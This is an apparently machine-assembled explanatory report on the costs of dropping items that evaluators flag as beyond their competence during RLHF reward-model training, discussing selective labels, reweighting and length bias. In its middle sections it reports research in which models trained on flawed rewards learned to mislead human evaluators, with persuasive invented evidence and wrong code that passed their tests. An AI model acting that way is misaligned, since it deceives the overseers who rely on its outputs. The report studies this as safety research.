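# The hidden costs of leaving out items that evaluators flag as beyond their competence

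## What happens when an evaluator says "I cannot judge this"

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers set it tasks, have people or other AI models judge its answers, and adjust it to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Sometimes the judge cannot assess an answer. A mathematician may receive a question in organic chemistry, or a contractor may have ten minutes for a proof that needs a day. The usual advice is to leave such cases out, since a missing judgement does less harm than a wrong one. It is less settled whether leaving them out does harm of its own, because they are rarely a random sample of all cases.

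In this report, an evaluator is a person or AI model whose judgement is used as a training signal or a test score. An item is a task together with either one output to judge or a pair of outputs to compare. A flag is an evaluator's statement that it is not competent to judge an item, and exclusion means removing flagged items so that they affect neither the training nor the score.

### How judgements become training

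The model being trained is called the policy. For each task, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training shifts those probabilities. Training takes far more scores than people can supply, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs in the evaluators' place. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, describe it as a model that takes a prompt and one or more responses and scores or ranks the responses by human preferences such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

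*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this arrangement to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its predicted reward. The system sent pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of that behaviour to a person, who chose the better clip. The reward model kept adjusting to fit all the choices so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

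The fitting step makes plain what a missing judgement does. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total reward that the reward model predicts for clip 1 and clip 2. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and looked for the reward model that minimises the sum, over all pairs in the database, of

−[μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the person's answer: 1 and 0 if clip 1 won, ½ and ½ for a tie. A tie still carries information. Its term is smallest when P is ½, so it pulls the two predicted rewards together. A pair that the person could not compare has no term in the sum at all.

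The policy may still produce the kind of behaviour that nobody could compare, and the reward model will score it by extrapolating from the pairs that people did compare. Excluding an item from the reward model's data therefore does not stop the policy from learning on similar items. Exclusion prevents that learning only where the evaluator's score goes directly to the policy.

### Gaps that the evaluator notices and gaps that it misses

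When an item is beyond an evaluator's competence, the evaluator may flag it, or may fail to notice and return a judgement that looks like any other. Flagging is usually considered safer, mostly because the developer then knows which items lack a trustworthy label and can count them, set them aside or pay for a second opinion. A confident error enters the data with the same weight as a correct label, and the policy then learns whatever the evaluator mistook for quality.

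Christiano and colleagues allowed for some error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for slips of attention but not for a consistent bias, such as a preference for proofs that merely look finished, because such a bias, unlike random answers, does not cancel out over many comparisons.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends this worry to research on making AI systems safe. In most fields, later work exposes undetected mistakes. The paper argues that safety research may not get this correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone catches the error. Training directly on human feedback is therefore not enough for such tasks, since "human approval does not indicate correctness".

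How many items an evaluator declines to judge depends on the instructions as well as the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors who judged Atari clips a "can't tell" button, but asked them to use it as little as possible unless they were truly confused. A contractor who half understood a clip would presumably have picked a winner, leaving the developer with no record of the uncertainty.

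### Why an item is beyond judgement

A task can be hard to verify for several reasons. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and it breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. A task can lack any one of these properties and still have the others. Four reasons for flagging matter most for what follows.

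An evaluator may know how to settle a question but lack the hours to do it, in which case a larger budget would remove the flag. These checks can be expensive. Yasunaga and colleagues recruited experts at $250 an hour to judge college-level questions in 30 subjects.

The item may lie outside the evaluator's field, in which case another evaluator might judge it easily. This problem depends on the match between evaluator and item, so it does not appear among the essay's five properties of tasks. In the extreme case, no human can follow the argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raises this possibility for systems more capable than people.

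An evaluator may be unable to judge an item because there is no agreed criterion for it. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on testing AI systems, calls a task fuzzier the harder it is to evaluate, and separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose results are hard to check. When the goal is unclear, spending more on evaluation brings in more opinions but doesn't by itself settle the criterion.

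An evaluator may also be unable to judge an item because its outcome is not yet known. Nobody can tell today whether the reasoning in a strategy memo is good, but in six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Such an item is better described as not yet judged than as impossible to judge.

Which remedies can work depends on why the evaluator cannot judge the item. Better pay helps when judging it costs too much, a better-qualified evaluator helps when it falls outside the first evaluator's field, and waiting helps when the outcome is not yet known. These remedies do little when there is no criterion for judging the item, unless someone chooses one.

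### Flags on tasks and flags on outputs

A task-level flag applies to every answer to a task. For example, a mathematician who doesn't know chemistry cannot judge any answer to a chemistry question. An output-level flag applies to one answer. The same mathematician may follow a standard two-page proof of a theorem but get lost in an unconventional forty-page proof of it.

Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their contractors contain an example of an output-level flag. One task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the researchers told contractors to expect many "can't tells" from clips in which the pendulum was off the side of the screen. The task was simple to judge, but a contractor's ability to judge a given clip depended on where the policy had moved the pendulum.

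Flags alone don't always show whether the problem is at the task level or the output level. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task itself would have looked unverifiable. An apparent task-level flag may therefore be an output-level flag that every output so far has received, and it can stop applying as the policy improves. The reverse presumably happens too, when outputs become too sophisticated for an evaluator who could judge the early ones.

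### Five things to do with a flagged item

A developer can drop a flagged item, score it as zero or neutral, penalise it, defer it to a better or more expensive evaluator, or label it with the original evaluator's best guess. An invented example shows how these options differ. A policy produces four outputs for one task, and the evaluator scores three of them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and flags the fourth. In a common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward), the push on each output is proportional to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. Training makes outputs with positive advantage more likely and outputs with negative advantage less likely. Here the baseline is the average reward on the task.

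| Treatment | Reward entered for the flagged output | Baseline | Advantages of the three judged outputs | Advantage of the flagged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | none | 0.60 | +0.30, 0, −0.30 | none |
| Score as zero | 0 | 0.45 | +0.45, +0.15, −0.15 | −0.45 |
| Score as neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.30, 0, −0.30 | 0 |
| Penalise | −1 | 0.20 | +0.70, +0.40, +0.10 | −1.20 |
| Defer | none yet | 0.60 | +0.30, 0, −0.30 | none yet |
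| Label anyway (guess: 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.25, −0.05, −0.35 | +0.15 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, scoring a flagged output 0 ranks it below an output that the evaluator judged poor, so 0 is not a neutral score. A neutral score equals the baseline, and in this simple setting it has the same effect as dropping the output. An explicit penalty lowers the baseline even more, so far that even the poor output is slightly reinforced.

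The arithmetic changes if the flag is on the task. The evaluator then flags all four outputs, a zero for each gives a baseline of zero, and every advantage is zero too, so the policy learns nothing from the task, just as if the developer had dropped it. (With a baseline averaged over many tasks, the zeros would count against all four outputs.)

### Exclusion in published practice

Exclusion is ordinary practice, though many of the items that developers exclude are not competence flags in the strict sense.

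Christiano and colleagues (2017) let contractors decline to judge a comparison. Contractors could choose a clip, press "tie" if both looked about the same, or press "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The database recorded ties with a ½–½ label and left out pairs marked as incomparable. The rule spread with the method to *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020), which states it in nearly the same words and describes a system where a neural network takes over the comparisons from a person partway through. The 2017 work also had a different rule for some clips that were hard to see. For the pendulum, contractors were to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one in which they could not see it, which amounts to a mild penalty for leaving the screen.

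Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems to train a reward model. Labellers for the dataset, PRM800K, could flag a step they did not know how to label, which they rarely did, or give up on a problem that was taking too long or had unclear instructions. For training, the researchers discarded all step labels where the labeller "was unable to complete the task", along with labels that served only for quality control. This cut the set by roughly a quarter, from 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to about 800,000 on 75,000. The published totals do not separate the two causes, so the share removed because of real competence flags could be much smaller.

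A near-tie differs from an abstention, because an annotator who calls a response marginally better has judged the pair and found little difference. For Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, annotators graded how strongly they preferred one response on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers trained only on pairs in the top two levels and discarded pairs of similar responses. *Llama 2* (2023) describes an earlier scale that combined near-ties and abstentions in one answer, "negligibly better or unsure". The share of pairs with similar responses rose dramatically over 14 weekly batches of annotation. Meta attributes the rise to improved models, which made it hard for annotators to choose between two good answers. That is plausible, but because the category includes "unsure", it is unclear how much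 of the rise came from annotators who lacked the competence to judge.

Disagreement between evaluators is a third ground for removal. To build a test for reward models, Yasunaga and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair of free-form responses. They excluded pairs on which all three gave different answers (one for each response and one for a tie) and pairs that the majority called a tie. Each annotator may have been confident in such cases, and their disagreement may come from a missing criterion or from an error by at least one of them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, started from three to five annotators per sample and kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another. Its developers also removed every sample that even one annotator had marked "Neither response is valid". An annotator who chooses that mark has judged both responses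 and rejected them, rather than flagging the sample as beyond their competence.

Labelling rules often penalise steps that are hard to judge, and these penalties are easy to overlook. PRM800K labelled a step negative unless all its computations "can be verified easily", so a correct step with a laborious calculation would be labelled negative. *VersaPRM* (2025) explicitly labels a step BAD if it takes extensive effort to verify, through detailed calculation or obscure references. *LeanPRM* (2026) shows an automated checker doing the same by accident. Its pipeline translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, and labels the step by whether the translation passes. In one example the mathematics is sound, but the translation names a library theorem in a form that the installed version does not accept, so the step is recorded as a misapplied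 theorem.

Labelling flagged items anyway is common when dropping them would remove too much material. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a pool of training problems that its developers sorted in advance into two groups. One held 8,967 problems with reliably checkable answers. The other held 16,287 problems, such as proofs and open-ended questions, that call for softer judgement, for instance by a generative reward model (one that writes out its assessment). Training only on the checkable problems would have removed nearly two-thirds of the pool.

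## The case for leaving flagged items out

The case for leaving flagged items out is that a model learns something false from a wrong label and may apply it to other items, whereas it learns nothing from an item with no label. When a label would be doubtful, leaving the item out is the cautious choice because the loss is small and the developer knows about it.

### Why a wrong label can cost more than a missing one

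Under the fitting rule that Christiano and colleagues used, a wrong label can do much more harm than a missing one. Suppose clip 1 is better, and the reward model already gives a probability of P = 0.9 that a person will prefer it. Each label changes the gap between the two predicted rewards, R₁ − R₂, in proportion to μ₁ − P. A correct label (μ₁ = 1) widens the gap by 0.1 units, and a wrong one (μ₁ = 0) narrows it by 0.9. It therefore takes about nine correct labels to make up for one wrong label, whereas a missing label leaves the gap unchanged.

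This doesn't yet show that a doubtful label is worse than none. Suppose evaluators get some type of comparison wrong a fraction e of the time, and their mistakes follow no pattern. With enough labels, P approaches 1 − e and the gap approaches ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for an error rate of 10%, 0.85 for 30% and zero for 50%. The reward model still ranks the better clip first as long as evaluators are right more than half the time. Even a hesitant guess is then useful, so the argument also needs the premise that evaluators who are out of their depth tend to err in the same direction.

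Evaluators who cannot follow a proof can still see how long it is and how confident it sounds, and these features probably influence their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or verbose. If confident-sounding proofs win most comparisons whether or not they are right, a reward model trained on those comparisons learns to reward confidence, including on tasks that evaluators could have judged properly.

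Excluding flagged items also leaves known gaps instead of hidden errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, draws a similar distinction for whole research programmes. If people and AI systems together fail to find a way to make the next model safe, they know they have failed, but if their safety assessment contains errors that nobody noticed, they are confident in a wrong assessment.

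### Errors that survive training

A second argument is that training on the evaluator's judgements removes the errors the evaluator catches and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose half of a policy's answers on a hard task are right, 40% contain an error that the evaluator will catch, and 10% contain one that it will miss. Rewarding approved answers drives out the 40%. If nothing else changes, five in six of the remaining answers are right, up from half, but the evaluator now catches none of the errors, where it used to catch four in five. The problem gets worse if a hidden error is easier to produce than a right answer, because the policy can then gain more approval without getting better at the task.

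*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* makes this argument about AI-generated research. Training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, and further training could make them even harder to spot. The paper concedes that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch, so for research this is largely a prediction.

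Wen and colleagues tested something close to it on two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people, working without time limits, had determined the right answers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (automatic checks of its output), which averaged 34 per problem.

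The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on answers with arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program.

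Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
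| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the increase either, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

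A control experiment strengthens the case for caution about labels. When the researchers trained on true correctness, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The trouble therefore came from flaws in the reward, not from training in general. The errors were also hard to catch afterwards. A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance on the models trained on the flawed reward, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

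The study gives less support to exclusion as the remedy. None of its training runs removed uncertain judgements, so it cannot show how much that would have helped. Its payments also discouraged evaluators from expressing doubt. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. For programs, answering 50% paid $2, while a verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, so an unsure evaluator lost nothing by picking a side at that level. The researchers designed the payments this way on purpose and warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

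With that caveat, the reading task results weaken the case for excluding flagged items. After training, evaluators more often reported 100% confidence in wrong answers. People who are certain don't flag, so a rule for handling flagged items would have left those judgements in the data. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, where making it easier to abstain might have caught some of the errors.

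### How hard cases spoil easy ones

The harms from bad labels described so far affect the hard items themselves or items that share a surface cue with them. Research on text classification gives a more general reason to worry that bad labels also harm items evaluators can judge well.

In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) use a simple model in which all annotators agree on easy items, but on hard items each flips a separate coin weighted by their own biases. Sometimes the annotators all give a hard item the same label by chance, so it looks easy. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov examine how many easy test items a classifier will get wrong because of hard items in its training data, which they call hard case bias.

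The case for leaving flagged items out depends on the learning method. One kind of learner draws the straight boundary between two classes that makes the fewest training mistakes. In the worst case, the hard items lie in a narrow band near the true boundary, with some easy items among them. The hard items' labels are effectively coin flips, and by chance they may favour the wrong class by a margin on the order of √N, where N is the size of the dataset. Moving the boundary to the far side of the band then reduces the total number of training mistakes but misclassifies the easy items in the band. Only about √N easy items can be misclassified this way, so the share of easy items affected shrinks as 1/√N. For 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, the paper cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that about 1% of easy items would be misclassified.

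That method is impractical on large datasets, so the paper also examines the voted perceptron, an algorithm then common in language processing. It goes through the examples one at a time, shifts its boundary whenever it gets one wrong, and classifies new items by a vote among all the boundaries it has held. In the paper's worst case, the hard items sit far out on one side. A mislabelled hard item pulls the boundary a long way towards it, which leaves the easy items in between on the wrong side. Under a simplified model of the algorithm, the boundary is misplaced for about two-thirds of the training run, and the share of easy items misclassified does not shrink as the dataset grows.

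Beigman and Beigman Klebanov suggest removing as many hard cases as possible from the training data. They expect disagreements with a second annotator to reveal about half of them. They also warn about a cheaper method, which trains one classifier to imitate each annotator and treats disagreement between the classifiers as a sign of a hard case. Each classifier would have picked up its own hard case bias, so the classifiers would also disagree on some easy items. If those items lay close to the true boundary, the method would discard the most informative data.

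Five years later, the same pair tested the idea on real annotations in *Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014). Twenty annotators had judged whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. The pair sorted the words by how much the annotators agreed and trained a linear classifier on different mixtures, repeating this with 25 random splits of the data.

| Training data | Accuracy on easy test items | Accuracy on hard test items |
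|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Dropping the hard items from training raised the classifier's score by 1.7 points on easy words and lowered it by 1.1 on hard ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The classifier used two measures of relatedness, one from patterns of word use and one from a dictionary-like database. Some hard items had high dictionary scores for far-fetched reasons, and training on them made the classifier give that measure less weight. It then missed easy cases where the dictionary link was sound, such as "stall" and "market" in the sense of places to sell things.

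This evidence supports leaving out hard items if a developer cares mainly about clear cases. A developer who cares about the hard ones should keep them, at least in this setting. A classifier trained on easy items did better on hard items than one trained only on hard items, and researchers have since made the same comparison with language models. However, the labels on the hard test items were only majority opinions, and a classifier with two features is much simpler than a modern reward model. The size of the effect may not carry over, even if its direction does.

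### Filtering at scale

Some research on supervising highly capable systems uses a graded form of exclusion. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data for a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) ask the weak model the same question several times and use its answers to estimate how reliable the label is. They then either discard the uncertain labels or give the reliable ones more weight, and report better results for the strong model. Both approaches multiply each item's term in the fitting rule by a weight, which is zero for excluded items. The weak model doesn't have to flag items itself, but the method still depends on its answers being less consistent when they are wrong.

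At the company Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered data on a much larger scale for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators verified pairs with the help of search engines and language models, and discarded any pair whose better response they could not determine. In some of these pairs, a user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words. Other language models, shown examples of the human verdicts, labelled more pairs. The second stage, which was automatic, kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified data and also with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

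On an early version of the data, Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained with and without the filter. After eight rounds of curation, the model trained on unfiltered pairs averaged 72.2 on benchmarks, while the one trained on filtered pairs averaged 79.0 with less data. Adding 12 million more unfiltered pairs barely improved the score. These results fit the claim that bad labels do more harm than missing ones.

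Another result complicates the case for exclusion. In many of the rejected pairs, the human or AI checkers preferred the response that the original label had marked as worse. When the researchers swapped those labels and put the pairs back, the score rose from 79.0 to 83.0. The discarded pairs were evidently useful, and exclusion is supposed to allow this kind of second look. The gain also indicates that much of what the filter removed was mislabelled rather than impossible to judge. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, so pairs that annotators said they couldn't judge can make up only a small fraction of the 14 million discarded.

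The filter's quality mattered a great deal. In a sample check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the final filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. When the researchers used two older reward models as the filter, agreement fell to about 71% and 60%. Filtering without human guidance scored only 74.2, little better than no filter.

Liu and colleagues write that "not all discarded preference pairs are incorrect or useless". They consider some bias in the removals unavoidable because language models and trained reward models did most of the filtering, and they leave the question of why particular pairs were dropped to future work. They also suspect that clean data helps so much partly because benchmark pairs have unusually clear winners. If so, the scores provide little evidence about the ambiguous pairs that the filter removed.

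### What the position assumes

The argument for exclusion depends on accurate flags. Evaluators may not notice that an item is beyond their competence, as evidently happened with some of the confident evaluators in the reading experiment, and their bad labels then stay in. They may also flag items they could have settled with a little more effort, which throws away good labels. If they give up most readily on unfamiliar but correct work, the lost labels will come disproportionately from that work.

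The case for leaving flagged items out also depends on there being few of them. If an evaluator declines one item in fifty, the training set is much the same without them. In practice, filters can remove far more. Skywork's removed 35% of the pairs, and 46% of the items in the word-relatedness data fell outside the easy groups. Removing that many items to improve label quality also changes what the policy practises on.

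Finally, leaving items out gives no direct training on them, so good behaviour has to carry over from the items that remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distrusts human approval, but it does not assume that this will happen. It points out that developers cannot directly measure how well training transfers to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on that task. They would have to understand generalisation well enough to predict the result, or find a better way to judge the task. If they found one, they would no longer have the same reason to leave the task out.

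## The case against: what exclusion does to the training set

Critics of exclusion look at the items that remain in the training set, whereas defenders ask whether a doubtful label on each flagged item would do more harm than no label. Evaluators usually flag hard items more often than easy ones, so exclusion reduces the share of hard tasks that the reward model and the policy learn from. It also leaves in the wrong labels of evaluators who misjudged a hard item without suspecting it.

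### The kept distribution

Write p(x) for the share of items of kind x before exclusion. The coverage of that kind, c(x), is the share of them that evaluators judge rather than flag. After exclusion, the kind's share of the training set is

p(x | not flagged) = p(x) × c(x) / C

where C is the coverage of all items together. A kind with below-average coverage shrinks as a share of the set, and a kind with above-average coverage grows.

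Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks, each with one output to judge. Of these, 700 are easy and 300 are hard, and evaluators flag 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Among the tasks they don't flag, they mislabel 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the start | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and excluded | 35 | 240 | 275 |
| Kept | 665 | 60 | 725 |
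| Share of the kept set | 92% | 8% | 100% |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 7 (1%) | 24 (40%) | 31 (4%) |

In an invented example, excluding 27.5% of the items cuts hard tasks from 30% of the set to 8%. Skywork's filter removed a larger share in practice, 35% of pairs.

The effect of exclusion on a reward model follows from the rule used to fit it to comparisons, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that this rule minimises the average gap between the reward model's predicted preference probabilities and evaluators' true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

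If flags depend only on the kind of task, exclusion changes these weights but not the true probabilities. Given enough data, a reward model flexible enough to match the evaluators on every pair would then reach the same answer, and the smaller share of hard tasks would only make it less precise. A model that can't match them on every pair has to trade accuracy on some tasks for accuracy on others. In the example, exclusion raises the weight of easy tasks from a little over twice that of hard ones to eleven times, so the trade-off will favour easy tasks.

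### Errors that nobody suspects

The kept set has an error rate of 4%, but 40% of its labels for hard tasks are wrong. A developer who rechecked 50 kept labels at random would expect to find about two errors, and only about four of the labels would be from hard tasks.

If evaluators had kept all 1,000 tasks and guessed on the 275 they flagged, getting half of those right, 17% of the labels would be wrong. Exclusion appears to cut that error rate by three-quarters, but on hard tasks alone it cuts the rate only from 48% to 40%. If the kept labels' error rates applied to the original mix of tasks, the overall rate would be 12.7%, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement comes from having fewer hard tasks to get wrong.

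Exclusion did keep out 120 wrong guesses on hard tasks, along with 120 right ones. As before, whether that is a gain depends on whether the wrong guesses mostly err in the same direction.

The labels that remain on hard tasks favor the better response only weakly. Under the formula given earlier for comparisons with random errors, the reward gap between the better and worse responses would settle near 4.6 for easy tasks and 0.4 for hard ones. On hard tasks, a small reward bonus for some irrelevant feature could therefore decide which output the policy learns to produce.

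Excluding flagged items removes the cases evaluators doubt but leaves in the errors they don't suspect. In the reading experiment described earlier, training a policy on a flawed reward made evaluators more often certain of wrong answers, so these errors may become more common as a policy learns.

### Missing not at random

So far, evaluators have flagged hard tasks regardless of whether the answer was good. Statisticians call labels missing at random if the chance that a label is missing depends only on features the developer has recorded, such as difficulty. They call labels missing not at random if, after accounting for those features, the chance still depends on what the label would have been.

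Suppose that, in the example, 150 of the 300 answers to hard tasks are good and 150 are bad. Good answers to hard tasks often take an unfamiliar route, so evaluators flag 90% of them. Bad answers more often contain a mistake that an evaluator can point to, so evaluators flag 70% of them. Evaluators still flag 240 answers, but the remaining 60 now include 15 good answers and 45 bad ones. Even if every remaining label is correct, only a quarter of the answers left in the data are good, compared with half of the original 300. A reward model fitted to such data would learn to score answers to hard tasks too low.

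Researchers who study courts, banks and hospitals call this problem selective labels. A court that refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) explains that as the data grow, a classifier's error rate on the labelled cases converges to its error rate among the kinds of people who get labels, which can differ from its error rate in the whole population. Collecting more data under the same selection rule doesn't close that gap.

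A correction is possible under two conditions. First, the decision that determines whether a case gets a label must carry no further information about that label once everything that influenced the decision, recorded or not, is accounted for. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. The first condition is hard to use when the influences are hard to record, such as a judge's impression of the defendant. An evaluator's reasons for flagging an item, such as half-remembered coursework or tiredness at the end of a shift, are no easier to record.

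### What reweighting can and can't repair

The standard correction is to weight each kept item by 1/c(x), the inverse of its chance of being kept. In the example, each easy task counts 1.05 times and each hard task five times, which restores the original mix of 700 and 300. The 24 wrong labels on hard tasks now count as 120, and the weighted set has an error rate of 12.7%. That figure accurately reflects the original mix, but the developer still has only 60 hard tasks to learn from, and any odd label among them also counts five times.

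Weighting can't correct for selection that depends on the label. Giving each of the 15 good and 45 bad answers a weight of five makes them count as 75 and 225, which is still one good answer in four. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn more generally, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, that weighting is not valid when selection depends on unrecorded factors that help predict the label.

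Zero coverage is worse than low coverage because reweighting cannot correct it. Suppose the 300 hard tasks consist of 150 long proofs, which evaluators always flag, and 150 short proofs, of which they judge 40%. The kept set then has 60 hard tasks, all of them short proofs. A developer who has recorded only "hard" computes a coverage of 20%, weights each kept task by five and appears to have recovered all 300. A developer who has also recorded length finds that the weight for long proofs would be 1/0, because the set contains none.

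Exclusion has reduced the number of short proofs that get judged, which costs money to fix. At 40% coverage, the developer can get 150 judged proofs by submitting 375. But no number of submissions will produce a judged long proof. Whether a developer finds low coverage or none depends partly on how finely they sort the tasks, and a coverage figure for a broad category can hide a subcategory with no coverage.

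Leaving out flagged pairs can create a gap in comparison data even when every output appears in some judged pair. Pukdee and colleagues note that adding the same constant to all the rewards for a task doesn't change the predicted preferences. Suppose evaluators compare conventional proofs with each other and unconventional proofs with each other, but flag every mixed pair. The remaining data for that task then don't determine how an unconventional proof should score relative to a conventional one, though the reward model will still score both.

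De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how a model behaves on cases without labels, using calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have a record of whether the child was later placed outside the home. A model trained on those reports gave fairly low risk scores to cases that workers were confident about dismissing, so its extrapolation agreed with their judgment. The researchers then built a partly simulated version of the data with far fewer investigated reports. This time the model extrapolated badly to the dismissed cases, and its scores on the labelled cases did not reveal this. The next section discusses whether a policy trained on judgeable tasks extrapolates well to the rest, but the Allegheny results show that extrapolation can work well or badly.

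Their remedy was to fill the empty region with the workers' own confident predictions. That works for a hotline, where cases lack outcomes because experts were sure about them, but not for flagged items, which lack labels because evaluators were unsure.

Chen and colleagues' remedy relies on differences between decision-makers. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes supply what the strict judge's records leave out. A developer could likewise send items at random to evaluators who differ in how readily they flag. But whether a released defendant reoffends doesn't depend on which judge released them, whereas an evaluator's label is the evaluator's own opinion, and one who rarely flags may be careless. Even for bail, the method gives only a range unless one accepts an assumption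 that Chen and colleagues themselves consider too strong. The developer also needs records of which evaluator saw which item, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that detailed logs of this are often missing.

### What easily judged pairs teach

The shift towards easy items could do harm because a reward model may not learn the same things from them as from hard ones. In easy pairs, the better response often has other advantages, such as being longer or better organised, so the model can get most of these pairs right by learning the surface cue.

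Suppose that picking the longer response gives the right answer for 65% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. This rule is right 60.5% of the time on the original mix and 63.8% on the kept set, so exclusion makes the shortcut slightly more rewarding. Exclusion also removes about a third of the items on which the shortcut fails, and nearly all of the removed failures are hard tasks.

The best-known evidence is from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023). In *A Long Way to Go*, they trained reward models of about 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on three sets of preference pairs: human judgements of long answers to questions, upvotes on technical answers, and artificially generated dialogue. The longer response was the labelled winner in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs respectively, a fairly slight imbalance. Over several passes through the data, the researchers tracked how strongly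 each reward model favoured the labelled winner of each pair.

For most pairs, the difference in predicted reward stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. The few confident predictions closely followed length, and most of the confident mistakes were cases where the model preferred the longer response but the label favoured the shorter one. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, the resulting policy beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons on the question-answering task, compared with 58% for the real reward model.

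These results fit the worry about easy pairs, but they don't test exclusion. The pairs were easy for the reward model, not necessarily for evaluators, and nobody had flagged any of them. Singhal and colleagues did try something close to the reverse of exclusion by training new reward models on roughly the half of the pairs that the first model had been least confident about. The new models were less accurate on all three datasets, falling from 70% to 59.5% on technical answers, and their scores still rose with length. The first model had evidently learned something useful from the easy pairs along with the cue.

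Balancing the pairs by length also had mixed results. On the question-answering data, it removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. For the technical answers, the balanced data led to a policy that wrote shorter answers and won 57% of comparisons against the standard policy.

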